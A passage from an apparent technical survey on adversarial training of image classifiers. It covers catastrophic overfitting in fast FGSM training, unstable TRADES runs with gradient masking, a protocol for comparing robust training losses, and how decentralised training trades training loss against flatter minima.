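F's logged loss is 0.95 lower than G's. If F's true adversarial risk were the logged 0.35, an attacker could make it misclassify at most about half of the training images. Under the stronger attack, F's loss is 1.70 higher than G's, which means the shortfall in the log was at least 2.75 for F and at least 0.10 for G. Even this ranking isn't certain, because 50-step PGD could still be underestimating G's loss. Only a shortfall in the model with the lower measured loss can overturn a ranking, since a shortfall in the other model would widen the gap, so it makes sense to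 attack the model with the lower loss hardest.

Exact verification removes the shortfall for very small networks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) exactly verified two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, one trained with 40-step PGD and the other with a one-step attack. Their accuracies under a PGD attack were 97.66% and 97.53%, respectively, while the exact figures were 96.7% and 96.8%. PGD had therefore overestimated each network's robustness by less than one percentage point. The order of the two networks changed, but the differences between them were far too small to matter. At ε = 0.3, exact verification would have taken too long.

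### Catastrophic overfitting

The shortfall can grow enormously when training uses the one-step attack FGSM. This attack moves every pixel by the full bound at once:

$$\hat\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x Q(w;\, x,\, y).$$

Each weight update then needs only two gradient computations. The result is exact if the loss is linear in the pixels throughout the permitted range.

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with ε = 8/255, and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

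| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random perturbation | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random perturbation | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random perturbation | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of about 12.

They called the failures in the first and last rows catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero on the training images, while the network remains robust to the attack it trains on. This differs from robust overfitting, which is a gap between results on training and test images.

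*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such run on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. FGSM therefore gave a good estimate of the adversarial loss until the collapse, after which its estimate was useless.

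Local linearity disappeared at the same moment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it by the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the bound. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away. In a small network, a single convolutional filter was enough to break local linearity. A full-length step then lands where the loss happens to be low, and training gets no signal that it is high elsewhere.

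Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it helped by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the permitted range instead of only at its corners, where every pixel changes by the maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from inside the range weren't essential.

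They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it in the range where the linear approximation is more accurate. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

Both versions only delay the collapse. At ε = 10/255, random-start training also ended at 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that at the usual setting, a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

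### What the recorded loss misses during a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step PGD attack did not reveal the collapse either, and accuracy under it rose to 86%. Its steps were 2/255 long, so it could reach a perturbation of only 6/255, although 8/255 was permitted.

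Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which had 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, the recorded loss rose or fell by no more than 7.5%, even though the attack was recomputed at every point, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value.

The 7.5% may matter more than it appears to. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4. In its common form with ten classes, this raises the lowest possible loss from zero to about 1.44, while assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the distance between 1.44 and 2.30.

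Pan argues that catastrophic overfitting is not an ordinary optimisation failure, because the training objective did not get worse. The recorded loss did not get worse, but the adversarial risk rose steeply. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore not evidence that a model can minimise its adversarial risk and still lack robustness.

Robust weights seem to remain easy to reach after a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training after each collapse were enough for FGSM training to recover, even without random starts. The run collapsed several times and still produced a robust network.

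### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by how they work, and the main families include randomised perturbations and adaptive step sizes. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 fast methods on both CIFAR datasets, using the same 18-layer network, the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs. GradAlign and ELLE both encourage local linearity, and GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, does so by penalising changes in gradient direction. NuAT penalises differences between predictions on neighbouring inputs, and LIET removes label information during training.

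| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 1,996 s |
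| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 2,943 s |

The best fast methods now come within half a point of PGD training with well under half the compute, but a method that works on one dataset can fail on another, as NuAT does. Plain FGSM scores above 0% because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD. ELLE's very large standard deviation is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.74 ± 3.46%, so the failed run must have looked fairly robust to PGD.

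*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the single attack step and reaches 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM. Training collapsed in one of three runs when the same recipe used an ordinary FGSM step.

Pan's own remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none of four with it, and the average AutoAttack accuracy with it was 50.45%. The safeguard is sensitive to timing. On one seed, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%,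 as Pan acknowledges. The safeguard doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

Researchers still don't agree on what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor attack, in which a planted pattern determines the network's output. On this account, the network overfits to a trigger in the perturbations.

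### How accurate the attack has to be

Yisen Wang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues studied the accuracy of the inner maximisation in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019). Their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), estimates how much loss an attack has left unclaimed. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \hat\delta^\top g,$$

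where $g$ is the loss gradient at the perturbed image. Take two pixels with a bound of 8, gradients of 0.02 and −0.01, and changes of +8 and −4. The first term is 0.24 and the second 0.20, which leaves 0.04. Moving the second pixel on to −8 would gain about that much. If the loss were concave in the pixels, FOSC would be an upper limit on the shortfall for that image. Deep networks offer no such guarantee.

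Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded that the inner maximisation has to be more accurate towards the end of training than at the start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the resulting proposal as starting training with FGSM and switching to PGD later. This fits their own finding that FGSM initially reaches at least 95% of the loss that PGD reaches. It also means that, if the attack is weak, a fall in recorded loss is less trustworthy late in training than early on.

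Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of attack steps and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 20.1% after training with two steps, 34.2% with four, and 48.9% with either 16 or 32. The two-step network was about as accurate, with and without an attack, as a network trained with 32 steps at ε = 2/255. Training with too few attack steps apparently had the same effect as training with a smaller ε.

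### TRADES runs that only look robust

Multi-step training can suffer from gradient masking too. This means that adversarial examples exist within the bound but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found it in TRADES, which researchers often use as a baseline. Its objective for one image is

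$$Q(w;\, x,\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the network's class probabilities, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Li and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. One normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run had 28.7% and 10.4%. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, reduced the unstable network's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its accuracy under PGD. Random search should not beat an attack that can follow the gradient, so the unstable network's gradients were probably misleading.

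The table shows how many runs out of ten were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1. A run was considered unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A weaker penalty, smaller batches and a high learning rate all made the failure more likely. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. More classes generally increased the risk too. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, none of six runs failed on CIFAR-10, but all three did on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These runs used a constant learning rate. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs with β = 1 still failed, but none did with β = 3 or 6.

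Training several networks and keeping the one with the best PGD accuracy would tend to select a much less robust model. Under the default settings, unstable runs averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD and 12.9% under AutoAttack, while normal runs averaged 24.4% and 20.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the perturbations TRADES uses. Its penalty measures only how much predictions differ between unaltered and attacked images, so a network can lower it by making the attack fail. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. This warning sign is easy to check for with any method, since leaving the image unchanged is always an allowed perturbation and the worst one therefore can't result in higher accuracy.

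FOSC also rose sharply when a run became unstable. Adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches restored normal training and brought AutoAttack accuracy back to 20.0%. Adversarial weight perturbation didn't help. But FOSC can't detect every kind of masking, because it is proportional to the size of the gradient. When very large output scores make the gradient almost zero, FOSC is almost zero too, however badly PGD performs.

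### Losses on different scales

Even with an exact attack, PGD training, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) record different quantities. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on an unaltered image and 0.5 under the worst perturbation. Suppose also that the worst weight change AWP allows would lower this to 0.4. The losses for this one network and image are:

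| Training objective | Calculation | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | $-\ln 0.5$ | 0.69 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | $-\ln 0.8 + 0.19$ | 0.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | $-\ln 0.8 + 6 \times 0.19$ | 1.38 |
| AWP | $-\ln 0.4$ | 0.92 |

The value 0.19 is the KL divergence between the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). The network is the same in every row, but the numbers differ by more than a factor of three.

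Evaluating all the trained networks on a single objective, such as the plain adversarial risk, puts their losses on the same scale. But a higher value for TRADES would not show that its optimiser had failed, because TRADES minimises a different objective.

### Why cross-entropy and error can disagree

An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly can still miss a mistake. Mianjy and Arora illustrate this with a classifier that simply uses its three input numbers as class scores. The input is (3, 2, 1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 0.7078. Two of the allowed perturbations give these results:

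| Perturbation | New scores | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.501, 0.5, 0) | (2.499, 2.5, 1) | 0.799 | second (wrong) |
| (−0.5, 0.47, 0.17) | (2.5, 2.47, 1.17) | 0.804 | first (right) |

The second perturbation has the higher loss because it also raises the score of the third class, but raising that score doesn't help change the predicted class. An attack guided by cross-entropy would select this perturbation and leave the image correctly classified.

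If the same rows were the outputs of two different networks on their worst perturbations, the network with the lower loss would be the one that misclassified the image. This is possible because, with more than two classes, a loss above $\ln 2$ doesn't imply a mistake. With ten classes, a correctly classified image can have a loss of almost 2.3.

Mianjy and Arora propose attacking with a reflected loss, which rewards probability on the wrong class. If $z$ is the margin by which the correct class leads in a two-class problem, the attack maximises $-\ln(1+e^{z})$ instead of $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Both increase as the margin shrinks, so they have the same worst perturbations, but the gradient of the reflected loss doesn't approach zero when $z$ is large.

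Using the reflected loss made a large difference for a small, ordinarily trained network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. Its robust test error was 3.3% under ordinary PGD and 28.6% under the reflected version. Even one-step FGSM gave an error of 23.6%, so the low PGD figure was due to a failed search. The reflected loss hardly mattered in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy with 16 steps at ε = 8/255 was 48.8%, against 48.9% with the ordinary loss. These experiments concern the choice of attack, so they don't show how often cross-entropy and error rank trained models differently.

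### A fair protocol

A fair comparison of training losses ignores the training logs and measures the finished models again:

1. Evaluate the weights that produced the reported robust accuracy. Pan and Yao list PGD training with and without weight averaging, and the two differ by 6.2 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The log records the loss of the unaveraged weights, so it can't account for a gain from averaging. Networks that normalise their internal signals with stored statistics also need statistics that match the averaged weights. In Pan's analysis, averaged weights with outdated statistics scored no better than chance.

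2. Use the same training images for every model, without random crops, flips or blended images. Training logs usually average over such changes, and over weights that change from batch to batch.

3. Attack every model with the same strong attack, and keep the highest loss found for each image across several restarts and search methods. Add steps until the loss stops rising. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack helps to reveal masking, and the loss under attack should never be lower than on the unaltered image.

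4. Compute plain cross-entropy with the true labels, leaving out label smoothing, the TRADES penalty and weight perturbations. Report robust training error alongside it, preferably under AutoAttack, and measure test error with the same attack as training error.

5. Train each method with several random seeds and report every run. An average can hide a collapse, as ELLE's does, and a few successes prove little. Three runs without a collapse are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collapse rate of up to 63%, and ten such runs with a rate of up to 26%.

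## Why lower training loss and flatter minima can conflict

Random noise during training can push the weights out of a sharp minimum, but it also keeps them from settling at the bottom of a flat one. The noise therefore looks harmful if robustness comes from lower training loss, but useful if it comes from flatter minima.

A model with one weight shows both effects. Suppose the loss rises by $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ when the weight is a distance $w$ from the bottom of a valley. Each step uses the gradient from one batch of $B$ images, which is $\lambda w$ plus a random error $s$ with variance $\sigma^2/B$. With step size μ, the update is

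$$w \leftarrow (1-\mu\lambda)\,w - \mu s.$$

The first term pulls the weight back towards the bottom, and the second knocks it away again. In the long run the two balance, and the average loss above the valley floor is

$$\frac{\mu\sigma^2}{2B(2-\mu\lambda)}.$$

With gradient noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, step size $\mu = 0.1$ and batch size $B = 128$, noise keeps the average loss about 0.0002 above the minimum in a very flat valley, and 20 times as far above it at a curvature of 19. Above a curvature of 20, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so the weight leaves the valley even without noise. A smaller step lets the weight settle lower, but also lets it stay in sharper valleys. Larger batches reduce the noise in every valley, including sharp ones that the noise might have helped the weight leave.

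### Three ways to combine the workers

When several workers share the training, disagreement between them is a second source of disturbance. Write $g_k(w)$ for the gradient that worker $k$ computes on its own batch of $B$ perturbed images. Centralised training keeps a single model and averages the gradients of all $K$ workers:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(w).$$

With 16 workers and 128 images each, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training with a batch of 2,048, so there is little noise left.

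In decentralised training, each worker has its own weights $w_k$ and attacks its images using its own model. Worker $k$ gives weight $a_{\ell k}$ to the model of worker $\ell$. These weights add up to 1, and they are zero for workers that aren't neighbours. In the diffusion method, each worker takes a gradient step first and averages afterwards:

$$\phi_k = w_k - \mu\, g_k(w_k), \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k}\,\phi_\ell.$$

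In the consensus method, it averages first and then applies a gradient computed at its old weights:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k}\, w_\ell, \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = \phi_k - \mu\, g_k(w_k).$$

The order of the gradient step and the averaging affects the result. Suppose two workers have weights 1 and 3, the loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, the step size is 0.1, and both take the plain average of the two models. Under diffusion, the gradient steps give 0.9 and 2.7, and averaging then puts both workers at 1.8. Under consensus, both start from the average of 2 but subtract gradients computed at their original weights, so they end at 1.9 and 1.7.

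Disagreement between the workers' models can also persist after training reaches a minimum. If the workers hold different images, their gradients average to zero there, but each worker's own gradient may still move its model away. For example, suppose two workers have opposite gradients of size 1, and one round of averaging halves the difference between their models. At a step size of 0.1, the two models settle on opposite sides of the minimum, each about 0.2 away with consensus and 0.1 away with diffusion. With a curvature of 1, this raises each worker's training loss by about 0.02 with consensus and 0.005 with diffusion. Larger batches don't reduce this extra loss, because it depends on which images each worker holds.

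### Judging flatness and loss together

Cao and colleagues took their approach from an earlier paper on ordinary training, *On the Trade-off Between Flatness and Optimization in Distributed Learning*, which Cao wrote with Wu, Yuan and Sayed (2025). In this approach, accuracy depends on both how flat the loss is around a minimum and how close the model gets to that minimum. According to Cao and colleagues, the earlier paper found that decentralised methods generally balance the two better than centralised training does, and so classify images more accurately.

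The shifted-valley picture makes the trade-off concrete. If the test valley lies a distance $s$ from the training valley and the weights jitter around the training minimum, the expected test loss is

$$J_0 + E + \tfrac12\lambda s^2,$$

where $J_0$ is the height of the valley floor and $E$ is the average training loss above it. In this invented example, both floors are at zero.

| Valley (invented) | Curvature λ | Excess training loss $E$ | Test loss, $s$ = 0.1 | Test loss, $s$ = 0.03 |
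|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.055 |
| Flat | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.205 |

The flat valley is better under the larger shift, despite its much higher training loss, but worse under the smaller one. So we can't rank the two models by flatness or training loss without some idea of how much the test landscape differs from the training one.

### The escaping-efficiency theorem

Cao and colleagues prove a result about all three methods near a local minimum $w^\star$ of the adversarial risk. They define escaping efficiency after $n$ steps as the workers' average loss above that minimum:

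$$\mathrm{ER}_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,J(w_{k,n}) - J(w^\star).$$

For small step sizes, large batches and weak attacks, they obtain

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{centralised:}\quad & \frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n),\\
\text{diffusion:}\quad & \frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n) + \mu^2 f_{\text{dif}}(n),\\
\text{consensus:}\quad & \frac{\mu}{B}\,e(n) + \mu^2 f_{\text{con}}(n).
\end{aligned}$$

The term they share comes from batch noise. For a single weight with curvature λ, it works out at

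$$e(n) = \tfrac14\sigma^2\left(1-(1-\mu\lambda)^{2(n+1)}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of single-image noise after averaging over the workers. In a flat valley this approaches its limit slowly, so over a short run the noise raises the loss more in a sharp valley.

The extra terms come from the workers' differences. Any disagreement can be broken down into patterns, each of which shrinks by a fixed factor $p$ in every round of averaging. If the workers' gradients at the minimum have size $g$ along one pattern, it contributes

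$$f_{\text{con}}(n) = \frac{\lambda}{2K}\left(g\,\frac{1-p^{\,n+1}}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad f_{\text{dif}}(n) = p^2 f_{\text{con}}(n).$$

Since $p$ lies between −1 and 1, diffusion always has the smaller extra term, and the order is centralised ≤ diffusion ≤ consensus. In the two-worker example, $p$ is ½, so diffusion's extra loss is a quarter of consensus's. If all the workers hold the same data, $g$ is zero and the three methods tie.

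A high $\mathrm{ER}_n$ means that the models' training loss is well above the minimum of the valley they are in, and that they are likely to leave the valley soon. Consensus has the highest $\mathrm{ER}_n$ of the three methods, so it is the best at escaping a valley and the worst at settling near the minimum.

That doesn't mean consensus must finish with the highest training loss. The theorem measures loss from the floor of one valley, and other valleys may be deeper. The optimisation error has two parts:

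$$J(w) - J^* = \underbrace{J(w^\star) - J^*}_{\text{height of the valley floor}} + \underbrace{J(w) - J(w^\star)}_{\text{loss above the floor}}.$$

The theorem ranks the methods only on the second part, how far the loss stays above the floor of the minimum. Suppose centralised training settles exactly on a floor 0.5 above the lowest reachable loss, while consensus training escapes to a minimum whose floor is only 0.2 above the lowest reachable loss and hovers 0.05 above that floor. The optimisation error is then 0.25 for consensus training and 0.5 for centralised training. The theorem is therefore compatible with Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which centralised training had the highest training error under strong attacks.

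How much the workers' disagreement raises the loss also depends on which model one uses at the end. The two workers in the example are on opposite sides of the minimum, so the average of their weights lies exactly on it. More generally, if the curvature is nearly the same for all the workers, averaging their final models removes the $\mu^2$ term from the loss and leaves the batch noise that all three methods share.

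Faster escape leads to flatter minima only if the models leave sharp valleys sooner than flat ones. In the formula for $f$, the loss above the floor is proportional to λ, so the models leave the sharper of two valleys first if the walls are the same height and the workers' gradients are the same size in both. A sharp valley with high walls could still hold them.

### Do the conditions hold in practice?

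The proof replaces the changing curvature along the training path with the curvature at the minimum. To make this approximation accurate enough, Cao and colleagues require $\epsilon \le O(\mu^2)$. They also require $1/B \le O(\mu)$, because with small batches the noise term would outweigh the differences between the methods.

Cao and colleagues started training with a step size of 0.1 and usually gave each worker 128 images per batch. On CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and that batch size, they lowered the step size at epochs 140, 210 and 280 of 350. The lower rows of the table are based on an assumed tenfold drop each time, as in Rice and colleagues' schedule.

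| Step size μ | $\mu/B$ at $B$ = 128 | $\mu^2$ | $\mu^{8/7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00078 | 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | 0.000078 | 0.0001 | 0.0052 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000078 | 0.000001 | 0.00037 |

At the start, $\mu^2$ is about 13 times $\mu/B$, which makes an effect of decentralisation more likely to be visible. After one drop the two are nearly equal, and after two drops $\mu/B$ is about eight times $\mu^2$.

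The unknown factors $e(n)$ and $f(n)$ could change this comparison a great deal. Averaging over 16 workers makes $e(n)$ smaller, while sparse networks make $f(n)$ larger. On a ring of 16 workers where each worker gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, the slowest pattern has $p \approx 0.95$, so the factor $1/(1-p)^2$ is about 390. But Cao and colleagues divided the training images among the workers at random, which keeps $g$, and therefore $f(n)$, small. With about 3,000 images each, a worker's average gradient typically differs from the overall average by only about a fiftieth of the spread between single images.

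The last column shows the largest Euclidean length that a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have under each of the three bounds in the experiments, for comparison with the condition on ε.

| Perturbation bound | ε | Greatest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At μ = 0.1, the smallest bound is close to $\mu^2$, the next is three times $\mu^2$, and the $\ell_2$ bound is 50 times $\mu^2$. After the first tenfold drop in μ, the bounds are about 120, 310 and 5,000 times $\mu^2$. The proof would also work with the weaker condition $\epsilon \le O(\mu^{8/7})$. Both $\ell_\infty$ bounds are below $\mu^{8/7}$ at the start, but all three bounds exceed it after the first drop.

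These comparisons are only illustrative. The notation $O(\mu^2)$ allows any constant factor, so no single pair of values can satisfy or violate the condition. The norm also matters. By raw ε, the $\ell_2$ attack looks by far the strongest, but Cao and colleagues class both it and the 3/255 attack as mild, which fits the Euclidean lengths much better.

Every drop in the step size makes the condition on ε harder to meet and weakens the $\mu^2$ term. The theorem is therefore most likely to apply early in training, but the final models come from the end of training. If the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, so a case in which centralised training produced the flattest model would not contradict it.

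The theorem also covers only $O(1/\mu)$ steps from a starting point near the minimum, or about 10 steps at μ = 0.1 if the hidden constant is 1. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 24 steps with 16 workers each using batches of 128.

The theorem also assumes that each image has exactly one worst perturbation, which keeps the adversarial risk differentiable. The kinks that Liu and colleagues blamed for slow training occur where this assumption fails. In their one-weight example, the kink is at $w = 0$, where every perturbation gives the same loss. For a large ε, the minimum is there too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need a different kind of analysis.

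### How disagreement favours flat regions

Disagreement can also move training towards flatter regions without any escape. Suppose two workers stand at equal distances $z$ on either side of their average $\bar w$. The average of the slopes they see is approximately

$$L'(\bar w) + \tfrac12 z^2 L'''(\bar w),$$

which is the slope of $L + \tfrac12 z^2 L''$. Since $L''$ is the curvature, the average model moves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness. The penalty has no effect in a perfectly quadratic valley, where the curvature is the same everywhere, but it favours the flatter side of an uneven one.

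Zhu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent*, prove a general version for ordinary training. As the workers' models come close together, their average follows the gradient of

$$L(\bar w) + \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[L(\bar w + u) - L(\bar w)\big],$$

where $u$ is Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the workers' deviations from the average. The second term resembles the average-case sharpness that Stutz and colleagues measured, except that the workers' spread determines the size and shape of the noise. It is an implicit form of sharpness-aware minimisation that needs no additional gradient computations.

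Unlike the noise in centralised training, this penalty doesn't weaken as the total batch grows. Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, using total batches of 1,024 and 8,192 unaltered images. They report that decentralised training generalised better than centralised training with large batches. Training accuracy was almost 100% in every run, so the benefit could not have come from a better fit to the training data.

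The benefit has limits because a sparser network lets the workers drift further apart, which strengthens the penalty but moves training further from the original objective. Zhu and colleagues note that large, sparse networks don't always give good validation results. They cite experiments by Kong and colleagues in which limiting disagreement at the start of training helped, as did keeping some of it in the middle.

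*Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) shows that decentralised training in effect penalises the distances between workers, with strength $1/(4\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the step size. As the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the strength rises from 2.5 to 250, so little disagreement between workers remains by the end of training. The pressure towards flatness therefore disappears as the model settles.

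Their remedy scales down the averaging step by the factor

$$\gamma = (\mu/\mu_{\max})^3.$$

When the step size has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, workers make only a thousandth of the usual correction towards their neighbours. The penalty on distance is then a hundredth of its initial strength, whereas with the usual correction it would have risen tenfold. With eight workers on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, reducing the correction this way lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy compared with either standard decentralised or centralised training.

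Wang and Johansson also found that the workers' deviations were no better aligned with the sharp directions than in standard decentralised training, so the stronger effect came from the size of the deviations. Every worker in this study could draw on the full dataset, so the disagreement arose from batch noise rather than from the lasting differences in data that the escaping-efficiency theorem requires. Averaging the workers' models to produce the final model avoids most of the loss that their disagreement causes.

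Reducing the step size during training is a compromise between lower training loss and flatter minima. Cao and colleagues suggest that large early steps help the algorithm find a flatter region and small later steps let it converge there. But in adversarial training, too many small steps cause robust overfitting, so the best checkpoint tends to come soon after the first drop in step size.

### Does adversarial training itself sharpen the landscape?

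So far the training method has decided how sharp the final valley is. The adversarial objective may also change the landscape itself, and two papers seem to disagree about the direction. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, analyse a linear classifier with two classes and an $\ell_2$ attacker. The worst-case loss on an image $x$ with label $y = \pm1$ is

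$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\|w\|}\right).$$

At the minimum they consider, the curvature is zero along $w$ and

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\|w\|}$$

in every direction at right angles to it. For weights of length 1, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 therefore doubles the curvature from 0.25 to 0.5. The attack always points against the weights, so when the weights turn, the attack turns with them and keeps the loss high.

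The proof depends on a very restrictive condition. It assumes that the gradient is zero for every training example separately, with finite weights. By Yamada and colleagues' own formula, this requires

$$y\,x = \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

for every example. All the inputs must therefore lie on a single line at a distance of exactly ε from the origin, where the attacker can cancel each of them completely. The loss at this minimum is $\ln 2$, the same as for guessing. Raising ε without changing the data breaks the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the natural experiment of training on one dataset with stronger and stronger attacks.

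Yamada and colleagues contrast this result with random noise, for which they show that the curvature tends to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. But in the random-noise case they let the loss on each example go to zero, which flattens the logistic loss whatever the perturbation. On data that remain separable under attack, the adversarial loss can also go to zero, and its curvature then vanishes.

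Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The loss landscape became sharper with stronger attacks both in logistic regression on two classes of digits and in an 18-layer residual network, where the generalisation gap also widened. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues rose with ε.

Feng and Paudice proved their slow-convergence theorem for linear models, but they also trained four types of neural network and tracked sharpness throughout. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. In ordinary training with this method, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, where η is the step size, and then hover around that level. Researchers call this the edge of stability. At a step size of 0.005, $2/\eta$ is 400.

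In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then it began to oscillate and declined over time to well below $2/\eta$. Feng and Paudice found this pattern with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, with one-step and multi-step attacks, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations in one type of network, sharpness behaved much as it does in ordinary training. The decline therefore doesn't come merely from using different inputs at every step.

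As sharpness declined over the longer full-batch run, the adversarial loss kept falling. Lower training loss and greater flatness can conflict, but this result shows that they don't at every stage of every run.

### A two-variable model of falling sharpness

Feng and Paudice explain how an attacker could cause the decline with a model that has weights $x$ and $y$ and the loss

$$\max_{|\delta|\le c}\; \ell\big((x+\delta)\,y\big).$$

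Here $c$ is the perturbation bound, and ℓ is the Huber loss, which is $s^2/2$ for an error $s$ of size at most 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

Without an attacker, every point with $xy = 0$ is a minimum. From the starting points studied, gradient descent brings $x$ to zero and leaves $y$ large. The sharpness there is $y^2$, which ends just below $2/\eta$. At a step size of $\eta = 0.005$, $y$ would be about 20.

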